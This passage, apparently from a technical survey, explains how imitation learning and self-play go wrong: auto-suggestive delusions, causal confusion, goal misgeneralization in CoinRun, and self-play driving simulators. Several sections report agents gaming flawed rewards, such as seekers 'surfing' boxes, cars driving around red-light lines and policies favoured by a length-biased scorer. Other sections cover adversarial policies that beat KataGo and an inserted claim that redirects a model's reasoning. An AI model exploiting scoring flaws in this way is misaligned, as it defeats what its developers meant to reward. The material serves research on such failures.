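Each product is the chance that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is in a given box, times the chance that the prize is in that box. Since the expert never opens the wrong one, the prize is certain to appear:

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1

This is a correct prediction about the expert. Now suppose the model has to open a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, and the expert opened each box half the time, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, whichever one that was. But a random choice carries no information about θ, which still has a probability of 1/2 for each box:

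P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × P(θ = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2) = 1/2

A model makes an error called an auto-suggestive delusion when it treats an action it generated as evidence about a hidden fact. It can learn from the action's effects, but not from having taken it. The arithmetic is the same as for the queen sacrifice, but here the model misreads its own move and may base later moves on the mistake.

The correction depends on knowing what causes what. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the agent had chosen, the choice would determine where the prize was, and P(prize | do(a = 1)) would be 1. The correction makes no difference when θ is in the model's input or is revealed indirectly by its observations, because the model's own action then adds no information about θ.

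### A choice that confirms itself

A delusion can grow over several rounds even when the evidence is against it. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a multi-armed bandit, in this case a set of five slot machines, or arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others each pay out 25 percent of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent.

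Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Failure is three times as likely if another arm is best, so the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model counts its own pull as an expert's, it first multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model assigns arm 3 a higher probability of being best after it fails.

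| How the model treats its own pull | Chance that arm 3 is best, before the pull | After the pull | After seeing no payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an expert's choice | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 20% | 8% |

Each version ran three times for 20 rounds, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the model treated its pulls as an expert's choices, one run pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only 5 times. Another mostly pulled arm 2, and the third found arm 1. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs chose arm 1 in at least 8 of the last 10 rounds. Three runs of each version are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the results differ.

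The better version amounts to Thompson sampling. In each round, the model draws a value of θ according to its current probabilities, then acts as the expert would if that value were true. It tries several arms while θ is uncertain and settles on one as payouts accumulate.

Language models can have the same problem because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author. A user's corrections can help only if they contain enough information about the hidden fact to outweigh the model's earlier text.

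Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires the expert to be present during training. The agent predicts the expert's action and then takes its own action, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals the right action, and training makes that action more probable. Over many tasks, the agent learns that its own past choices are not evidence about θ.

This doesn't work with recordings alone. Once the agent departs from what the expert did, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the agent's action doesn't help, because it may come from a task with a different θ. The difficulty would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and results. In 2021 they considered it an open problem.

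### The brake light

They also set aside a different fault, which they call observational confounding. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, made with a camera that shows the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver very well because braking usually lasts for more than one frame. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives well.

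Causal confusion occurs when an imitator mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. One symptom is that extra information makes the imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a driving simulation based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

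They produced the same effect deliberately by printing the player's previous action as a number on the screen of several Atari games. In Pong, the imitator that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this version, in which an imitator relies on the previous action, the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

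De Haan and colleagues looked for the real causes by training a single network that could use or ignore each input, then trying different combinations of inputs in the environment and favouring those that earned the most reward. This method identified the right inputs within tens of attempts in two control tasks, but it worked less well when each input mixed real causes with irrelevant features. Asking an expert what to do in selected situations also helped in the control tasks, but not in the Atari games.

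The driving network and the box-opening model fail for different reasons. The driving network has all the information it needs, since the camera shows the pedestrian, but it relies on the wrong part of the image, while the box-opening model lacks the one fact that determined the expert's choice. Covering the dashboard fixes the driving network. The bandit model can't ignore its past pulls, because it needs them to match each payout to an arm, but it has to use them only for that. The two faults can still look alike from the outside, because both can make an agent repeat what it has just done.

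### Expecting to play badly later

Training data can also be a poor guide to how the model itself will act later. Douglas and colleagues study models that learn from many players' games, each labelled as a success or a failure. To make such a model act, one gives it the success label and has it predict the next action. That prediction depends on how the players in the data played after each action, even though the model itself might play much better. The model therefore chooses an action as if its later actions will be as poor as those in the training data, a problem Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

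The example is a game of three rounds. In each round, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose the training data comes from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds. After a first heart, they win half the time. Hearts therefore start two thirds of the winning games:

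P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model that imitates the winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it always wins when it does. Every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more, so the model plays those too. Its predictions are accurate for games played by the random players, but wrong for games it plays itself.

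The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and retrain it on them. Its own games contain no failed attempts at three diamonds, so a first diamond now wins twice as often as a first heart. Each retraining therefore doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond.

| Player | Odds of diamond to heart as first card | Wins after a diamond | Wins after a heart | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
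| Random players | 1:1 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model imitating their winning games | 1:2 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 2:1 | 100% | 50% | 83.3% |
| After three | 4:1 | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The first model already wins more than the random players, although it chooses the right first card less often than they do. Its better play in the last two rounds more than makes up for this.

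### When repeated retraining reaches the best policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in a large class of games. For a game with a single action, the proof is short. Write π₀(a) for the probability of action a in the original data and p(win | a) for how often it wins. Keeping only the wins multiplies the probability of each action by its win rate, so after k rounds:

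πₖ(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × p(win | a)ᵏ

If one action wins 50 percent of the time and another wins 40 percent, the odds in favour of the better one grow by a factor of 1.25 each round, or about 9 over ten rounds. For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last action, which improves first. That determines the value of the action before it, and so on to the start of the game.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and steps, and a fixed starting state. The only reward is for a win, and it comes at the end. The original policy must also give every action some probability in every state. This last condition matters a great deal in practice because if π₀(a) is zero, it stays zero however good the action is, so retraining can't discover a move that nobody in the data made. The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's search guarded against a similar problem.

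The proof also assumes that each model exactly summarizes the games it learned from. A real network trained on a limited number of games only approximates them and may lose rare winning moves before they become common.

For auto-suggestive delusions, exact retraining removes the error in one step. Once the model chooses boxes at random, half its choices reveal a frog. A model trained on those results learns that opening a box finds the prize half the time, which is P(prize | do(a)). This works only if each new game places the prize independently of the model's choice and the environment returns the real result.

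Retraining without real results can strengthen a model's delusions. Ortega and colleagues consider a language model whose output goes back into its training data. If nothing marks which statements were guesses, the next model learns from the guesses as though informed people had written them.

### The padlock and noughts and crosses

Douglas and colleagues tested both claims with small networks. In the first experiment, a padlock has 15 switches that start in random positions, and a player flips one switch per turn until all of them match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code. The network could learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five.

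In the expert games, flipping one of the last switches always moved it to the right position, so the network learned to predict that the lock would open after its own flips too. In a smaller version with three changing digits, flipping the last three switches one after another tries only 4 of the 8 possible combinations, but the network predicts with almost complete confidence that the lock will open.

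The researchers measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the network's predicted chance of success and the true chance. A network that was certain of an event with a true chance of 1 in 4 would score 1.386. They then retrained the network on its own games, labelled with what actually happened.

| Network | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
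| Then retrained on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | – | 0.05% |

Retraining reduced the delusion measure to about an eighth of its earlier value but hardly changed how often the lock opened. The network had learned to treat the last five digits as unknown, but not how to find them. The last row shows a benefit of expert data. The network learned false estimates of its chances from the experts' games, but it also learned the ten fixed digits, which it had barely begun to learn from random play.

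The researchers tested for predictor-policy incoherence using noughts and crosses. They trained a network on all 255,168 possible games, gave it the label for a win and had it play against random moves. They then retrained it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The incoherence columns show how much the network's choices with the win label differ from its choices without it.

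| Network | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first | Incoherence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round of retraining. Measured incoherence fell and then rose again, and for the player going first it ended higher than it began. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that retraining improves play than it is for the explanation of why. The results are still consistent with the theorem, under which incoherence has to vanish only in the limit. Even in the three-card game, the incoherence of the first choice barely changes at first, measuring 0.057, 0.059, 0.057 and 0.044 over the first four steps.

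### What self-play shares with retraining

Douglas and colleagues distinguish this kind of retraining from self-play. Their method works even in a single-player game and is meant to remove misleading information that the model took from its original data. The convergence theorem assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't apply to self-play, where a better copy of the model changes the result of every move.

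The two methods nevertheless correct the errors in the same way. The agent chooses its actions without the expert's hidden knowledge, so they no longer reflect that knowledge. The environment then returns the real outcome, so an action that worked only for someone with that knowledge fails in the new data.

Self-play also reduces predictor-policy incoherence, because its value function reflects how copies of the agent finish the game. In the three-card game, the value of a first diamond would depend on how well the agent now plays the remaining rounds, and the random players would soon stop affecting that value. Douglas and colleagues note that the tree search in AlphaGo Zero can also reduce this incoherence, since it evaluates a move by following it with strong moves.

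### How the fault returns in a log of self-play

An expert's hidden knowledge disappears from the data only if the learner sees everything that the acting copy saw, and in card games the learner may not. In an invented game with a four-card deck containing one ace, the player draws a card each hand and may bet one chip, which the opponent always matches. A player who bets wins the opponent's chip with the ace and loses their own with any other card.

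A self-play agent soon learns to bet only when it holds the ace. Over 10,000 hands, it bets about 2,500 times and wins every time. If the log records the bets and results but not the cards, a model trained on it learns that betting always wins. If the model then bets on every hand, it wins a quarter of them, and its average result per bet is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 chips instead of the +1 in the log. The data is confounded even though no human took part, because the agent's bets depended on its card, which the log omits.

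*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows how this harms an agent that plans from its own past experience. In the paper's example, an agent that visits a forest is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. An experienced agent hugs only teddy bears. If its planning model receives the list of actions but not which bear appeared, the model learns to predict a reward of about 1 for going to the forest and hugging a bear. The true value of deciding in advance to hug whichever bear appears is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

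The agent could also stay at home, which earns 0.6. Even an agent that looks before hugging earns only 0.5 on average in the forest, so staying at home is best, but the confounded model leads the agent to choose the forest.

Their remedy is to give the model a variable through which the hidden information influenced the action. In the card game, this could be the probability with which the agent intended to bet. It works only if the agent sometimes bets without the ace, since otherwise the log contains no such bets to learn from. Suppose it bets on 10 percent of its other hands. The log then contains about 2,500 bets with an intended probability of 100 percent, all won, and 750 with an intended probability of 10 percent, all lost. Pooling them gives a win rate of 77 percent, which is still wrong. Weighting the two groups by how often each situation occurs gives the right answer:

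0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

This holds against an opponent who always matches the bet. An opponent who learned that a bet signals the ace would start to fold, and betting without the ace would then become profitable.

### What passive data can teach

A model trained only on recordings can sometimes learn to act well. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that imitation can teach a model how to experiment, provided that it can run its own experiments after training.

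In the simplest test, five variables influenced one another through links that changed from one episode to the next. An expert set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The model learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In the training episodes, variable D never influenced variable E, but in the tests D was the main way to influence E. The model still achieved close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal strategy better than simpler rules based on correlations or on repeating the most successful experiment.

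These results are compatible with the prize-or-frog problem because the expert here starts out knowing no more than the model. It works through the variables in order from a random starting point, so its choice of experiments doesn't depend on hidden knowledge of the links. Its later choices do depend on the links, but by then the recording includes what the experiments revealed. An imitator that copies the experiments gets the same information. In the prize-or-frog problem, the expert has nothing to discover, so there is no experiment to copy.

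Explanations can also supply information that a record of actions leaves out. In another test, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, in shape and in texture, so the recordings didn't show which feature mattered. When the features no longer coincided, models that had also learned to predict written explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

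Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which had learned only to predict text. They gave it four examples of experiments in which features such as colour or shape mattered, then a new case in which texture mattered. It could solve the new case only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The tasks were small, with few possible experiments, and the researchers do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning or that confounding is no longer a problem.

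### Tests on language models, 2025 and 2026

None of these later studies repeated the prize-or-frog problem with a large language model, but several tested whether models infer too much from their own past actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma2 models written histories of a ten-armed bandit. A random policy had produced the histories, and the researchers repeated the last action up to 100 times, so the repetitions were no sign that the action was good. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14 percent of the time, but it still explored too little and tended to stay with the best arm it had found.

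They compare the small model's habit to the copycat problem and suggest that it comes from learning to predict text. This fits the account of delusion but doesn't confirm it, since a model that simply tends to repeat frequent words would behave the same way. The large model's result shows that size can help with at least this symptom.

Training the models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and rewards made them explore more and act on their knowledge more often, though their exploration remained worse than optimal. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models given such training lost less reward on average than the original model but more often abandoned the best arm for good. In most episodes they chose the best arm either almost always or almost never. An agent that stops pulling an arm also stops receiving evidence about it, so real outcomes can correct only its mistakes about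 the arms it still pulls.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model's own errors affect its later answers. The models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total of the numbers. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They counted an update as correct if it added the right number, even when the previous total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected.

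Their explanation is that models learn to predict what usually follows, and a history full of errors is usually followed by more errors. This is close to the mechanism behind predictor-policy incoherence, in which past actions are evidence about who is acting. A history of mistakes suggests a careless writer, and the model continues as that writer would. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a simple counter, adding 1 each turn, in conditions where they failed to maintain the running total.

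The effect disappeared in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Sinha's tests included Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights, so extra training can't fully explain the difference. A model that works out the sum again can rely less on its earlier answers.

But written reasoning can introduce misleading evidence of its own. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid task and added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where the probability was at least 95 percent. Comparison with neutral sentences of a similar form indicated that the content of the claim caused most of the effect. This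 isn't strictly an auto-suggestive delusion, because the researchers wrote the sentence and changing course after an apparent correction may be reasonable. But the model usually changed its action even though the claim came with no supporting evidence.

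## When the environment or the score is biased, 2019 to 2026

An agent that chooses its own actions and sees the results can correct many of the errors it would learn from records of an expert's actions. But a result can expose an error only if the error changed that result. In some environments, the error never changes the results during training, and some scoring rules reward the error. Every copy of the agent then has the same error, and more games between copies don't remove it.

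### Features that always coincide

In a hypothetical race, two copies of an agent start at the left end of a course, and the first to touch a coin wins. The coin is always against the wall at the right end. An agent that heads for the coin takes the same path as one that heads for the wall, so they win the same races.

The same holds for any two features that are equal in every state the game can reach. Let R be the true reward, which depends on one feature, and let R′ be the same formula with the other feature in its place. Write J for the expected reward when policy π₁ plays policy π₂. For every pair of policies:

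J(π₁, π₂) under R = J(π₁, π₂) under R′

The two rewards are equal in every game, so no set of games can show which one is right, however long training lasts. Keeping old versions or training exploiters doesn't help, because the rewards are equal in their games too.

How the agent learns then determines which feature it relies on. Suppose it predicts the reward as w₁ × coin + w₂ × wall. The coin input is 1 at the coin, and the wall input is 3 at the wall because the wall fills more of the screen. The reward is 1, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 predict every race perfectly. If both weights start at zero, each update changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, so training ends with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. After training, the agent predicts a reward of 0.9 for the wall alone and 0.1 for the coin alone. Further races don't change the weights because the training error is already zero.

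An opponent can separate the features if the rules allow it. If runners could pick up the coin and throw it backwards, a copy that did so would beat one that kept running for the wall, and self-play would probably produce this strategy. Self-play varies the players' actions, so it can remove only the coincidences that those actions can break.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested what an agent learns from such a coincidence. Each agent played alone, so the experiments are evidence about reinforcement learning in general and apply to self-play only through the argument above.

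In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the level. The levels varied in every other respect, and the agent learned to finish them reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

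They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. A follow-up paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), shows why a success rate alone can hide it. An agent trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran past coins that it didn't happen to touch, so the small difference could come from its skill at staying alive.

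The agent's value function had also learned a substitute for the coin from the same training levels, but a different one from the policy's. It gave high values to positions at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases.

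When just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often, and a higher percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But how much the position has to vary in training depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

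An imperfect coincidence in training can also mislead agents. In another set of mazes, agents earned points for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they couldn't use.

Sometimes the training data fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Someone who wanted the agent to reach lines would call this a failure, but nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

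### What exploration can and can't fix

Clare Lyle and colleagues proposed robust exploration as a remedy for causal confusion in a 2021 workshop paper, cited in *ReCCoVER* (2022), a paper on detecting such confusion. An agent explores when it tries actions that it doesn't currently rate highest. Exploration could help the chess program from the first section, which always both castled and exchanged queens, because the rules let it do one without the other. But it can't help in the original CoinRun levels, where no sequence of moves leads to a coin away from the wall, so somebody has to change the levels.

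The same limit applies to later proposals. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for "causal entropy", the average of −log π(a | do(s)), where π(a | do(s)) is the probability of action a when an intervention sets the state to s. The reward is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions, and the paper presents it as a way to make policies robust to confounders. More varied actions produce more varied data, but only within the states the environment contains.

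### A score that favours long answers

A biased score causes a different problem, because the agent can learn the wrong thing even when it observes everything that matters. Suppose two copies of a program answer the same question, and the answer with the higher score wins. Answer X has quality 1.0 and score 1.0. Answer Y has quality 0.8 but wins with a score of 1.3, because the scorer adds 0.5 for its greater length. Learned judges of language models can have this kind of bias.

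Y beats X every time. If a copy chooses Y with probability p, and a tie counts as half a win, then playing Y against it earns an average of 1 − p/2 wins per game, and playing X earns (1 − p)/2. Y therefore earns half a win more per game than X for any p, so training moves both copies towards Y.

| How often each copy chooses Y | Average score | Win rate against a copy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
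| 0% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.30 | 50% | 0.80 |

A developer who tracked the first two results would see a rising score and an even contest, and could detect the decline only by measuring quality separately.

It is tempting to think that the bias cancels because the same scorer marks both players. It does cancel when both give answer Y, since each gets the extra 0.5. But the program learns from comparisons between X and Y, where the difference in score is the difference in quality plus the difference in bias:

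(0.8 − 1.0) + (0.5 − 0) = +0.3

This error differs between the options and reverses their ranking, whereas TD-Gammon's errors were about equal for the moves it compared. Scoring players against each other therefore doesn't cancel the bias, and it hides the bias when both copies have the same preference.

More varied opponents would not help either, because an exploiter trained with the same scorer could at best tie by also choosing Y. Always choosing Y is a Nash equilibrium with zero exploitability, but the game's rules reward length.

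### Flawed physics in hide-and-seek

A simulator's physics can be wrong, as well as its score. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. One to three hiders tried to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. The hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if any was seen, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 percent of a game, the seekers couldn't move and neither side earned a reward.

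The agents received no reward for using objects, but competition led them to use them. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected progress to end there.

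After 380 million games in total, the seekers found another way into the shelter by climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box and "surfing" it there. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it could move both itself and the box. In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building, although small teams often ran out of time.

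Packt Hub's account of the project lists other exploits. Hiders used faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. If the designers did not penalise hiders for leaving the area, in rare cases they took a box and kept running.

Baker and colleagues did randomise the training worlds, varying the number of agents and boxes, the shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. This variety helped the agents learn. All six stages of strategy appeared with full randomisation, but only two appeared when a single hider faced a single seeker with fixed objects and no walls. Yet every world had the same physics engine, so the seekers could not learn from this variety that a person can't surf on a box. They didn't learn it from the hiders' countermeasure either, and both teams treated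 surfing as something boxes could be used for.

Accurate physics would not have prevented every surprise. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, before the chase began, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, which was an excellent strategy under the rules. The researchers could not have identified this behaviour from rewards and ratings, which indicate at most that a team is winning more often. They found such behaviour by watching the games and tracking how the agents moved objects.

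### Self-play driving

If the danger comes from what stays constant during training, self-play should work better in an environment where almost everything varies. The best evidence for this comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train a policy without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025).

One network with 6 million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 of them in each simulated world. The eight maps contain only 136 km of road in total, but the program randomly rescales, shears and flips them. It also varies the vehicles' size and handling and adds noise to what agents observe and how they move.

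The reward combines progress towards a destination with penalties for collisions, running red lights and rough driving, and each agent also gets its own random weights for these terms. Agents observe only their own weights. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. As in fictitious co-play, a policy that relied on everyone else behaving as it does would do badly.

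Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. Most of the driving was uneventful, so the program discarded up to 80 percent of the data and kept the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Many skills, such as merging from three roads into one, became reliable only after 90 million km or more.

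Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier programs on all three, even though each of those programs had been built for its particular benchmark. In Waymax, which uses scenarios recorded on real roads, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others occurred because the scenario began with a collision or another vehicle swerved into it. In nuPlan, also based on recorded driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged that none were its fault. The researchers assessed fault themselves, but even the raw collision rates are low.

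This is strong evidence that self-play can prepare an agent for roads and traffic it has never seen, but weaker evidence about driving among people. In both benchmarks, a set of rules called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles, although the paper describes the recorded scenarios as containing human drivers. No person could therefore react to the policy, misread it or take advantage of it. The other vehicles followed paths that people had taken in Waymax and the middle of the lane in nuPlan. Each test lasted 8 to 14 seconds.

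The paper reports over 3 million km of driving between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. But in this test, copies of the policy drove all the vehicles, with reward weights set to favour safety and less noise than in training, so the figure only measures how safely cautious copies of the policy drive among one another.

### What stayed constant

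Later papers point out two things that Gigaflow did not vary. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps, and *SHRED* (2026) notes that its pedestrians and cyclists moved according to the same equations as cars. The policy can handle real street layouts in benchmarks, so the synthetic maps did less harm than one might expect. A pedestrian who steps sideways off a kerb is a harder test, because the policy trained only with pedestrians who steer like vehicles.

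Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. Their work gives the most direct evidence from self-play for the shared-bias argument. In early versions, the cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator allowed it, so the researchers added limits on friction. They also varied how strongly each car responded to the controls by up to 10 percent, without including this variation in the policy's inputs. When they trained without it, every copy of the policy learned to rely on steering that always responded the same way. In the CARLA simulator, these policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

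The score also missed some red-light violations. The simulator drew each red light as a line across the lane entering a junction and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently. Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although its designers seem to have modelled them in much the same way, and Sisask and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

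They also tested whether the policy understood stop lines, which in Tartu usually mean that a driver must give way. In 63 scenarios, two copies of the policy approached a junction on course to collide, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. They never collided, but in 59 percent of cases the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario, so the copies had settled who goes first without using the line. Nothing in their training rewarded them for using it, and because the copies never collided with each other, their safety record didn't reveal that they hadn't learned the rule. The policy could still collide with a human driver who expects it to obey the stop line.

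These policies were much weaker than Gigaflow's. The better of the two by most measures had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's policy and scored 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, where Gigaflow's scored 93. Its faults show what self-play can miss, but Gigaflow's policy may not have the same faults.

Training on more varied roads and adding a little human data both seem to reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps without human data caused a collision in 42.8 percent of tests among rule-based drivers. The rate fell to 5.8 percent with 1,000 maps and 3.2 percent with 10,000, but was no lower with 50,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 percent. Adding three hours helped less, reducing it to 21.8 percent.

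### Real roads

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such policies to real vehicles. Their policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, with some noise, whereas a real car must estimate them from cameras and other sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to simulated camera images. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to real-world use, and rewards its agents for driving like a model of human drivers.

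PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it trains its SuperDrive system with self-play as well as real driving. A separate safety layer checks the learned policy's proposed paths for collisions before the truck follows one. This is the company's own account. Because of the safety layer, even a good road record would not show how safe the self-play policy is by itself.

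## Superhuman programs with weaknesses that self-play missed, 2020 to 2026

Self-play can also fail in games whose rules and results are exact. One way to find such failures is to train an opponent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat one particular agent. An adversarial policy follows the rules of the game, whereas some other attacks distort what the agent observes or, as in Kujur (2026), *When Actions Disappear*, remove some of the agent's legal moves.

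In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues used adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned a zero-sum game by self-play. The robots played below human level, so greater skill might have removed their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues add that an adversary there can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. They chose Go as a harder test because its moves are discrete and its best programs are far stronger than any person.

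### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. KataGo was frozen during the attack, so it could not learn from its losses. The adversary played against it and learned only from its own moves. In ordinary self-play, a program's look-ahead search models the opponent as a copy of the program. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its internal weights.

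The adversary began with random weights, so a full-strength KataGo would have beaten it almost every time. It therefore trained first against early versions of KataGo that didn't search, and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It then faced the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. A visit is roughly one simulation of the tree search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area does not count for a player while enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left some stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computation. Wang and colleagues then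 gave KataGo a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

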